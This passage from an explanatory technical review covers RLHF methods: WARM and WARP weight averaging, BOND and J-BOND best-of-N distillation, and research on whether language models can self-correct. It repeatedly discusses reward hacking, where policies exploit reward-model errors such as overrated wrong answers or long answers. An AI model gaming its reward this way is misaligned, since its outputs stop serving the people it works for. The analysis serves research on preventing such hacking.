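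The best-of-N experiments used up to 8 summaries per post from one SFT policy and up to 1,000 from another. A separate, larger reward model scored the chosen summaries as a control. WARM did better than the ensemble and the single models, both with clean labels and with 25% of labels swapped. The AI labeller preferred WARM's choices to randomly picked summaries in up to 92.5% of comparisons.

In one of these tests, the second most accurate individual reward model picked better summaries than the most accurate one. Developers who keep only the model with the best test accuracy may therefore keep the wrong one, and averaging several models makes that choice less important.

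With reinforcement learning, the control score first rose and then collapsed, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Averaging more reward models, up to six, raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Using all ten delayed the collapse further without raising the peak, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. Even with two models, WARM did better than the two-model ensemble. The best KL penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, since the policy could move further from the SFT model before reward hacking began.

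In the headline result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps with six-model WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. The WARM policy also won 99.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, the highest win rate for any policy in the experiment.

Both figures come from judgments by the same AI labeller that produced the training labels. As with the "gold" model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this is a reasonable way to measure reward hacking. The 79.4% figure shows that WARM's policy satisfied the labeller's preferences much better than the other policy. It doesn't show how often people would prefer summaries from WARM's policy, and it can't reveal any bias in the labeller.

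Ramé and colleagues used the same 92,000 comparisons to choose which reward models to average and to report their accuracy, so those accuracies may be slightly too high. This affects the win rate less, because they chose the single reward model in the same way. In the comparison with ensembles, they limited the ensemble to two members to save computing power, so the results don't show whether a six-model ensemble would have matched six-model WARM.

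### WARP: averaging the policies

WARM leaves the reinforcement learning unchanged. Five months later, many of the same researchers introduced weight averaged rewarded policies (WARP), which averages policy weights in three ways. They wanted a higher reward for a given KL divergence from the SFT model, so that the policy would forget less of its earlier training and stay where the reward model is reliable.

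**A moving anchor.** Ordinary RLHF measures the KL penalty from the SFT model throughout. WARP measures it from a moving average of the policy's own weights, which it updates after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ema}} + \mu\,\theta, \qquad \mu = 0.01$$

The moving average starts at the SFT model. After 100 steps, the SFT weights make up 37% of it, and after 500 steps less than 1%. The penalty therefore restricts how quickly the policy changes more than how far it ends up from the SFT model. (BOND, the subject of the next section, also uses a moving anchor.)

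In the experiments, a fixed SFT anchor with $\beta = 0.1$ constrained the policy so much that its reward soon stopped rising. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. Ramé and colleagues attribute most of that gain in reward to hacking. The moving anchor reached higher rewards than the fixed anchor without such a large increase in KL divergence.

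**Spherical interpolation.** WARP trains $M$ policies separately from the same starting weights, with the prompts in a different order for each, and then merges them. Let $\delta^1$ and $\delta^2$ be the changes that training made to the weights of two policies, and $\Omega$ the angle between them. The merged policy is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{slerp}} = \theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta^2$$

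Ramé and colleagues found that the two changes are nearly at right angles. With $\Omega = 90°$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, spherical interpolation gives each change a coefficient of 0.71. If the two changes are equally large, the merged change is just as large. A plain average would use coefficients of 0.5, making the merged change 29% smaller and pulling the policy back towards where it started. Spherical interpolation gave a higher reward than either original policy or plain averaging, at a slightly higher KL divergence. WARP applies the formula to each layer separately because the angle differs between layers.

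**Interpolation back to the start.** The last step moves the merged policy part of the way back towards its initial weights:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{slerp}}$$

This is the merged policy at $\eta = 1$ and the starting model at $\eta = 0$. Reducing $\eta$ lowers both the reward and the KL divergence, but the KL divergence falls proportionally more. A developer can get a range of policies without further training by trying several values of $\eta$. In the experiments, these policies had higher rewards than those from the original training runs at the same KL divergence.

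The policy with $\eta = 0.3$ becomes the starting model for the next iteration, which trains a new set of policies from it, each with its own moving anchor, and merges them in the same way. Because only 30% of the change is kept, the new starting model loses little of its earlier ability, and it already earns a higher reward than the previous one.

### WARP on Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B with two policies per iteration and five iterations. They compared the resulting models with Mistral's open models on held-out prompts. The scores below are averages in which "slightly better" counts as 0.5, "better" as 1, "much better" as 1.5, a tie as 0, and losses as negative.

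| Gemma 7B policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1.0 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Release 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One training run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, first iteration | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, third iteration | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, fifth iteration | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A score of 0.18 is a modest lead, equivalent to being slightly better on 36% of prompts and tied on the rest. Progress stopped after the third iteration.

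The third-iteration policy also outperformed Gemma 7B release 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks. It scored 66.8% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for release 1.1, and 31.0% on MATH, compared with 25.6%. The smallest gain was on the general knowledge test MMLU, where it scored 57.6%, compared with 56.4%. These tests don't depend on the reward model, so they are evidence that WARP increased rewards without weakening the model's other abilities. But release 1.1 isn't a controlled baseline. Its training may have differed from WARP's in many ways, and the benchmark table doesn't include a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts and reward model.

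A bigger gap in the evidence concerns the computing power used for training. Each iteration trained two policies, for 9,000 steps each in the first iteration, 7,000 in each of the next two, and 5,000 in each of the last two. That adds up to 46,000 steps by the end of the third iteration and 66,000 by the end of the fifth, about five and seven times as many as a single 9,000-step run. The two policies in an iteration can train in parallel, and the final model takes no more computing power to use. Ramé and colleagues regard the extra training as an advantage because it gives developers a way to turn more computing power into better alignment. But the side-by-side comparison includes no single policy trained for 46,000 steps, or tuned over five runs, so it doesn't show that WARP is the best use of that computing power.

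WARP's effect on reward hacking is also less direct than WARM's. Ramé and colleagues trained their policies with the largest reward model they had, so they had no larger one to use as a control. Their plots of reward against KL divergence use the same reward model, so a policy that had found a new way to exploit it would look better on them. The indirect argument is still plausible. If a policy gets the same reward while staying closer to the SFT model, the reward model is more likely to have scored its answers accurately. But if the reward model overrates long answers even near the SFT model, both policies in an iteration will probably learn to write them, and merging the policies won't correct this.

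### Later evidence on merging

Both papers used fairly small models, so their results may not carry over to much larger ones. The most extensive evidence on size comes from another Google collaboration, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). Yadav, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 models with 1 billion to 64 billion parameters on eight types of task, then merged two to eight of these specialist models at a time. Across 384 experiments, larger models were consistently easier to merge, and merging worked better when the specialists came from a model that could already follow instructions. At the largest sizes, four merging formulas performed about equally well.

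These findings suggest that model size shouldn't be an obstacle to WARM or WARP, and that the merging formula may matter less for large models, although spherical interpolation wasn't one of the four formulas tested. However, the specialists all came from supervised training, and each had learned a different task. WARM and WARP merge models trained on the same task, so there is less to combine, and the models are more likely to share faults.

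Adding more models eventually stops helping. *USA* (2026), which proposes a way to train specialists that are easier to merge, cites a 2025 finding that each extra model adds less than the one before, so the first few provide most of the benefit. WARM's peak stopped rising after six reward models. But WARP's rewards were still improving at five merged policies, the most that Ramé and colleagues tried.

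Researchers have continued to look for ways to get the variety of a reward model ensemble with fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layer, and others whose members differ in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. It cites a comparison in which the LoRA version was better at preventing reward hacking. It proposes merging the parts of a mixture-of-experts reward model, in which different inputs normally activate different parts of the network. All of these methods can save computing resources, but if the members share a pretrained model and a preference dataset, they are also exposed to the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues identified.

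Merged policies also have other uses. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges models within iterative DPO, because a single model can become too specialized under continuous optimization. *Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025) starts RLHF on reasoning models from a merged model, much as WARP starts each new iteration from one.

According to *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), studies of why merging works have dealt almost entirely with models from supervised fine-tuning, and few researchers have examined how reinforcement learning affects merging. The existing theory fits WARM fairly well because reward models train on labelled examples. It is less useful for predicting when WARP can safely merge two policies that have explored different answers.

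## How does BOND distil best-of-N sampling into one model?

Like WARP, published a month earlier, BOND (best-of-N distillation) uses extra compute during training, but it does so to remove the main drawback of best-of-N sampling, which is having to generate N answers for every request. It trains a policy to write, in a single attempt, the kind of answer that best-of-N would pick from the SFT model's attempts. To give the policy a target, Sessa and colleagues first worked out how often best-of-N returns each possible answer.

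### What best-of-N does to an answer's probability

Let $q(y)$ be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than $y$. Best-of-N returns $y$ when one of the N draws is $y$ and the other N−1 all score lower. Any of the N draws could be the one that produces $y$, and each of the others scores lower with probability $q(y)$. If there are no ties and each individual answer is rare, this gives

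$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; N\, q(y)^{N-1}$$

With N = 4, an answer at the 95th percentile becomes 3.43 times as likely as before, a median answer half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile 0.004 times as likely.

If an answer is common, several draws can produce it, and the formula needs a correction. The exact probability that best-of-N returns $y$ is the chance that all N draws score no higher than $y$, minus the chance that they all score lower. In the train example, the reward model ranks the answers D, A, B, C from worst to best, with quantiles of 20%, 60%, 90% and 100%. Best-of-4 therefore returns C with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, and B with probability $0.9^4 - 0.6^4$, or 53%.

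*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the fact that best-of-N never makes an answer more than N times as likely. An answer that the SFT model writes once in a million attempts will appear at most four times in a million under best-of-4, however good it is. RLHF has no such limit, because a high enough score can multiply an answer's probability by any amount.

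Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) showed in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-N's win rate against the SFT model is always within one percentage point of the highest that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence. Best-of-N wins $N/(N+1)$ of comparisons at a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$. For N = 4, that is 80% at 0.64, and for N = 16 it is 94% at 1.84. These figures assume that the score used to pick the answers also decides which answer wins, so they don't measure the damage from a faulty reward model.

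### The link to RLHF

The best-of-N distribution has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy from the first section, with the reference probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward. The two match if the reward is the log quantile and the penalty strength depends on N:

$$r_{\mathrm{BOND}}(y) = \log q(y), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

(This leaves out the correction for common answers, which made little difference in Sessa and colleagues' experiments.) Choosing N therefore sets the KL penalty. Best-of-4 corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$, and best-of-100 to about 0.01.

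Quantiles depend only on how the reward model ranks the answers. If it scored the wrong answer C at 10 instead of 3, ordinary RLHF with $\beta = 1$ would give C 99.8% of the time, up from 36%, but best-of-4 would still return it 34% of the time. The logarithm also rewards avoiding bad answers more than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median adds 1.6 to the reward, while moving from the median to the 90th percentile adds only 0.6.

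Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two features make BOND more robust to reward hacking than standard RLHF. They don't test this in the July 2024 version of their paper. The argument is plausible for a reward model that sometimes gives absurdly high scores, but ranking doesn't help if the wrong answer already ranks first, as C does. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N eventually makes answers worse too, and Liu and colleagues, in their statistical review of RLHF, say it aggravates the problem of a misspecified reward model.

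Discarding the size of the scores also has a drawback. If every answer to one prompt scores between 2.0 and 2.1, BOND gives the differences as much weight as if the scores ran from 0 to 10. Gui and colleagues note that this makes a target based on win rates unsuitable when rewards have a meaningful scale. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) offers an alternative that keeps the scale. It adds a temperature that softens the choice between the n answers, and its results approach the optimal RLHF policy for the original scores as n grows, with an error proportional to $1/n$.

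The log quantile also appears in reward modelling. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies reward models trained on pairs in which the preferred answer is the best of N and the rejected one is an independent draw from the same model. With unlimited data, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives a reward equal to the logarithm of $\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Under the formula above, this is $(N-1)\log q(y)$ plus a constant, so BOND's target would be the optimum of ordinary RLHF with $\beta = 1$ on that reward model.

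### Two ways to approach the target

A policy can be far from the best-of-N distribution in two ways, and the KL divergence measures a different one depending on its direction.

The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is large when the policy rarely gives answers that best-of-N often returns. Minimizing it means running best-of-N on the training prompts and fine-tuning the policy on the answers it selects, much like the filtered self-training in ReST.

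The backward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$, is large when the policy often gives answers that best-of-N rarely returns. Its gradient is

$$-(N-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y)\left(\log q(y) - \frac{1}{N-1}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient REINFORCE would use for RLHF with the BOND reward. To estimate an answer's quantile, a developer can sample several answers from the reference policy and count how many score no higher than it does.

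The train example shows how the two directions disagree. Here are two policies that a training run might pass through on its way to best-of-4:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 (target) | 13% | 53% | 34% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| SFT model | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| Narrow policy | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1.22 | 0.55 |

The SFT model is closer to the target by the forward KL, because it assigns a reasonable probability to every answer that best-of-4 returns. The narrow policy is closer by the backward KL, because it seldom gives D. A policy trained on the forward KL alone can still write too many bad answers, while one trained on the backward KL alone can write nearly the same thing every time.

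BOND minimizes a weighted average of the forward and backward KL divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. Sessa and colleagues tested it on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy was a T5 model, and a second T5 model rewarded summaries that followed logically from the article. The researchers estimated each reward quantile from 16 samples during training and used 32 samples to measure the distance from best-of-N.

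With N = 8, weighting the forward and backward KL equally reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone did worse on the other. The equal mixture raised the average log quantile about as much as the backward KL alone, and much more than the forward KL alone. The pattern was the same with N = 4 and N = 16.

Sampling 16 extra answers to every prompt is slow, so Sessa and colleagues also trained a language model to predict quantiles from the prompt and answer. It learned from one reference sample per prompt and produced results very similar to those from sampling. Unlike sampling, it can apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones.

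### Reaching a large N by repetition

A large N causes problems even if the developer has enough compute to draw the samples. The target raises the quantile to the power N−1, which magnifies small errors in the quantile estimate. If the estimate for an answer is 0.97 and the true quantile is 0.95, the answer's target probability is only 2% too high at N = 2 but almost eight times the correct value at N = 100.

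Iterative BOND avoids this by distilling best-of-2 sampling repeatedly. In each round, the policy learns to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an anchor, which starts as the SFT model. The trained policy then becomes the anchor for the next round. The best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the best of four, so M rounds amount to best-of-$2^M$, and ten rounds to best-of-1,024.

For the train question, perfect distillation would give these results:

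| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | A | B | C | D | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 1 | 2 | 32% | 45% | 19% | 4% | 77% |
| 2 | 4 | 13% | 53% | 34% | 0.2% | 65% |
| 3 | 8 | 2% | 41% | 57% | under 0.1% | 43% |
| 4 | 16 | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% | under 0.1% | 19% |
| 5 | 32 | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% | under 0.1% | 3% |

The first round removes most of the unhelpful D answers and improves accuracy. After that, the policy increasingly gives the answer that the reward model overrates. With iterative BOND, the developer doesn't have to choose N in advance but still has to decide when to stop iterating.

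On XSum, Sessa and colleagues compared ordinary BOND at N = 4, 8 and 16 with iterative BOND, which distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4 sampling and updated its anchor every 1,000 steps. Ordinary BOND's reward levelled off, soonest for the smallest N, while iterative BOND's kept rising. At the same KL divergence, the two had essentially the same reward quantiles, so iterative BOND's higher reward came from letting the policy drift further.

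In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved that repeated best-of-N converges to a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each policy's payoff is the average logarithm of its chance of scoring at least as well as the other. With a fixed reward model and no penalty, the policy ends up giving only top-scoring answers, which in the train example means C every time. If each round also mixes in some of the original reference policy, in the right proportions, the process converges to an equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, so the reference policy has a permanent influence.

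A developer who uses best-of-N sampling directly faces the equivalent decision of how large to make N. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate from logged answers how well each N would perform. The developer can then pick the N with the highest estimated value or, more cautiously, the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over the reference policy. The researchers tested this approach on GSM8K with several reward models.

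### J-BOND, step by step

J-BOND is the practical version of iterative BOND, and the J stands for Jeffreys. Generating text is the slowest part of online training, so J-BOND uses only three answers per prompt. Each training step works as follows:

1. **Sample.** The policy writes one answer, $y$, and the anchor writes two. The reward model scores all three.
2. **Imitate the winner.** For the forward KL, the policy takes the better of the two anchor answers as an SFT example.
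3. **Judge the policy's own answer.** For the backward KL, $y$ gets a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers. Otherwise it gets 0.
4. **Charge for drift.** The algorithm subtracts $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y))$ from that reward. The penalty has full strength because $1/(N-1) = 1$ when N = 2. Subtracting the average result for the other answers in the batch is optional and reduces noise.
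5. **Add regularization.** A second KL penalty, with an adjustable strength $\gamma$, holds the policy closer to the anchor.
6. **Update the policy.** The policy takes one step on the weighted sum of these parts. The Gemma experiments gave the forward and backward parts equal weight.
7. **Move the anchor.** As in WARP, the anchor's weights move a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the policy's.

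J-BOND uses a fixed penalty of −log 16, whose average approximates the log quantile, because two samples are too few to estimate the log quantile directly. The fraction of the two that score no higher than $y$ can only be 0, ½ or 1, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The penalty applies when both anchor answers score higher than $y$, which happens with probability $(1-q)^2$, so the average reward is $-(1-q)^2\log 16$. For a median answer, this is a quarter of −log 16, or $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is exactly the log quantile. Sessa and colleagues chose 16 to make the two agree at that point.

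The fit is also fairly close elsewhere, as the train example shows when the anchor is the SFT model:

| Answer | Quantile | Chance that both anchor answers score higher | Average J-BOND reward | Log quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20% | 64% | −1.77 | −1.61 |
| A | 60% | 16% | −0.44 | −0.51 |
| B | 90% | 1% | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

J-BOND's approximation of the log quantile is worst for very bad answers. At the first percentile, the log quantile is −4.6, but the J-BOND reward averages −2.7 and cannot go below −2.77. Sessa and colleagues also tried a separate reward for answers that beat one anchor answer and lost to the other, but saw no benefit.

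Both of J-BOND's KL penalties measure distance from the moving anchor, so neither ties the policy to the SFT model. In Yang and colleagues' terms, J-BOND is closer to repeated best-of-N without a permanent reference.

### What the Gemma experiments tested

Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and 7B on conversational prompts, starting from SFT models and using a large reward model. Three of their comparisons changed one part of J-BOND at a time:

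- **Type of anchor (7B).** They compared the moving average with an anchor that copied the policy's weights every 50 steps. Reward rose equally fast, but KL divergence grew much less with the moving average.
- **Anchor speed (2B).** They tried values of $\eta$ of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The faster the anchor moved, the faster the reward rose.
- **Extra regularization (2B).** They tried values of $\gamma$ of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Higher values slowed the policy's drift and gave more reward at a given KL divergence.

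The main comparison was between J-BOND and REINFORCE on Gemma 7B, with REINFORCE run at penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. REINFORCE sampled two answers per prompt and used each as the baseline for the other. Its results depended heavily on the penalty, with stronger penalties giving lower rewards and lower KL divergence. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its KL divergence grew steadily, and it reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

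Sessa and colleagues say this removes the need to choose a penalty strength. A developer using J-BOND must still choose $\eta$, $\gamma$ and a stopping point, but can choose the stopping point after the run from saved checkpoints. With REINFORCE, trying another penalty strength requires another run.

The comparison doesn't show that distilling best-of-N caused the difference. The REINFORCE runs measured their penalty from the fixed SFT model, while J-BOND used a moving anchor, which had already improved results in the WARP experiments. A REINFORCE run with the same moving anchor would have separated the two effects, but the July 2024 paper doesn't include one.

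The paper also doesn't compare J-BOND on Gemma with best-of-N sampling, so readers can't tell how much of the original method's quality is lost in distillation. The plots use the training reward model's scores, so they can't reveal reward hacking. A second reward model or human raters could have tested the robustness conjecture directly. The abstract mentions better benchmark results, but the paper refers readers to the Gemma report for them. Google trained some of the released Gemma models with J-BOND.

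### Other ways to distil best-of-N

Two university groups had the same idea at almost the same time. Their experiments use smaller models but include some comparisons missing from the Gemma tests.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derived the same target at ETH Zürich. Their method, vBoN, minimizes only the backward KL, using PPO. Before training, it samples many answers to each prompt from the reference policy and stores their scores to look up quantiles later. Because N appears only in the formula, raising it from 10 to 100 requires no more samples. In their tests, the quantile estimates had settled by about 250 samples per prompt. As few as 32 gave competitive results and took only ten minutes on one GPU.

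They first trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, running each method at many penalty strengths or values of N. They then counted the runs on the Pareto front, where no other run had both a better result and less drift. The table gives each fine-tuning method's share of those runs.

| Method | Front for win rate and KL | Front for average reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
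| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

The distilled models all still performed worse than best-of-N sampling. Fine-tuning on best-of-N winners worked badly and moved the model too far from its starting point for the reward it gained.

On Reddit summaries, Amini and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and scored the results with a larger, 6.9-billion-parameter reward model that wasn't used in training. At low sampling temperatures, which favour the model's most probable words, vBoN did significantly better than PPO. At higher temperatures the two were about equal. This is some evidence that a quantile reward doesn't merely exploit the training reward model, but it's weak because both reward models were built for the same summarization data and may share errors, and the PPO policy had only one penalty strength.

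Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, is offline. The SFT model writes n answers to each prompt, and the policy trains on the best and the worst with two losses. One is SFT on the best answer. The other is IPO's squared loss. IPO normally leaves the target gap between the two answers to the developer, but here the best-of-n formula determines it:

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

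The sum in brackets is the average gap between the log quantiles of the best and worst of n answers. For n = 8, the target is 18.1.

The SFT term is needed because the IPO loss can reach its target by making both answers less likely, as in the earlier example of a policy that learned to say "I'm not sure." When Gui and colleagues used the IPO loss alone, the lost probability tended to shift to very long answers. They tested the combined loss on Pythia 2.8B with Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries, using an existing reward model as the ground truth for preferences. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and drift than DPO or IPO, both of which nearly doubled the average answer length to reach similar win rates.

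The BoNBoN researchers suggest that the advantage of online over offline training may be artificial, since an offline method can learn a nearly optimal target. They didn't compare BoNBoN with an online method. Amini and colleagues did, and BoNBoN performed much worse than their online method, vBoN. It also lost much of its quality at higher sampling temperatures. However, the film-review test wasn't entirely fair to BoNBoN, because BoNBoN learned from two answers per prompt while DPO learned from six.

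### A test of J-BOND on Llama

Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind thought iterative BOND took too much compute to train, so they looked for a more efficient method. They showed that removing the logarithm from the game that iterative BOND solves barely changes the equilibrium when the KL penalty is weak. The resulting game is the win-rate game from Nash learning. Their method, WIND, samples two answers per prompt from the current policy and fits the next policy by regression to the preference model's outputs.

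With exact updates, WIND approaches the equilibrium much faster than Nash-MD is guaranteed to. Each update divides the remaining KL divergence by at least $1 + \eta\beta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta$ and $\beta$ both set to 0.1, a thousand updates reduce the divergence by a factor of at least 20,000.

They compared WIND with their own variant of J-BOND and with self-play preference optimization (SPPO), all starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each method trained for three rounds on 20,000 prompts per round. Each cell in the table gives the result after one round, then the result after three. HellaSwag tests common sense, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate conversations.

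| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-BOND variant | 76.1%, 76.1% | 77.7%, 77.4% | 7.86, 7.78 |
| SPPO | 75.4%, 74.9% | 79.8%, 80.9% | 8.03, 7.91 |
| WIND | 75.8%, 77.2% | 78.7%, 79.3% | 7.99, 8.20 |

The J-BOND variant did not improve in its second and third rounds, although iterating is supposed to bring continuous improvement. But the differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. It also omits the starting model, so it doesn't show whether the first round helped. Yang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method. The result is a reason for caution about applying J-BOND outside Google's own setup, but it is far from a failed replication.

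### Training a model that will be sampled N times

Distillation makes sense when the policy will generate only one answer per prompt. If a developer can keep using best-of-N after training, a different policy may be better. Suppose there are two coding problems and a reliable checker. Policy 1 always solves the first problem and never solves the second, while Policy 2 solves each of them 40% of the time. With one attempt per problem, Policy 1 averages 50% and Policy 2 averages 40%. With four attempts, Policy 1 still averages 50%, but Policy 2 reaches 87%.

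Google researchers have developed methods for this case, including InfAlign and best-of-N-aware fine-tuning. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts the second, by Chow and colleagues, with BOND. BOND moves the policy towards a best-of-N distribution, whereas Chow and colleagues apply the loss to the answer that best-of-N returns from the policy. Picking the highest score is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation that becomes more selective as N grows. In the reinforcement learning version, they train with REINFORCE on the answers that best-of-N selects.

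*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) pursues the same goal by maximizing the expected best reward among $k$ answers. Its algorithm adds up the best rewards in all the groups of $k$ that contain a sampled answer, then divides by the total number of groups to get that answer's credit. Suppose the samples for the train question are one each of D, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $k = 2$. D belongs to three of the six possible pairs, whose best scores are 1, 2 and 3, so its credit is 6/6, or 1. A also gets 1, B gets 1.17 and C gets 1.5.

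D is not penalized relative to A here, because the user will see whichever answer it's paired with instead. BOND's log quantile penalizes D far more than A, since a distilled policy generates only one answer. The two approaches therefore train a policy differently, and a developer has to know how many answers the finished system will generate before choosing between them. Both rely on the reward model's ranking, so either will train the policy badly if that model wrongly ranks C first.

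## Can reinforcement learning teach self-correction and verification?

On problems with checkable answers, a reward model can overrate wrong ones. The policy could find and fix these mistakes itself, or a better verifier could reject them. Google DeepMind researchers worked on both approaches between October 2023 and October 2024, starting with evidence that existing models were bad at correcting themselves.

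### Asking a model to check its work

Several papers had reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced these gains to flaws in those papers' experiments. They tested three OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 2 on GSM8K's school maths problems and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its prompt. The table shows accuracy before any review and after two rounds.

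| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | CommonSenseQA, before | CommonSenseQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo's losses amount to two or three questions out of 200, but every model did worse on both tests. Rewording the review prompt didn't help.

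The earlier papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the models never revised an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Guessing would have done almost as well, since each question has five options and trying two of the remaining four at random would raise accuracy to about 88%.

When a model reviews its answers without access to the correct ones, its accuracy can fall even if it fixes a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If it then fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, it gains six correct answers and loses eight. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it spoiled right answers more often than it fixed wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded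 that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Huang and colleagues also criticized unequal comparisons. In one popular method, several copies of a model debate a question. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Another paper had asked a model to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but its first prompt didn't make clear that all of them had to appear. When Huang and colleagues included this requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

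These results are about reasoning, and Huang and colleagues accept that self-review can improve a response's style or safety, which models judge more accurately. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position in its title, but a Google DeepMind team reviewing the literature three months later found no major work in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction.

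### Why imitating corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to correct itself using only its own outputs. They first tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of corrections. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted each MATH problem twice, and between attempts they told it that its solution might contain an error. They gave the same instruction whether or not the first attempt was right, so the model had to judge whether it needed correcting.

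One dataset, STaR, kept only the cases in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other, Pair-SFT, matched wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem. A second version of each also included pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
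| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

(The last two columns are shares of all problems.)

Every example in the plain STaR dataset corrects a wrong answer, and the model trained on it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. With added pairs in which both answers were right, the STaR model rarely changed whether an answer was right, and the Pair-SFT model never did. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse. The fine-tuned models often repeated their first attempt word for word or made trivial edits.

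The other problem is that the mistakes in the dataset differ from those the trained model makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model but worse at correcting its own. Tang and colleagues studied the same weakness of fixed datasets in preference training.

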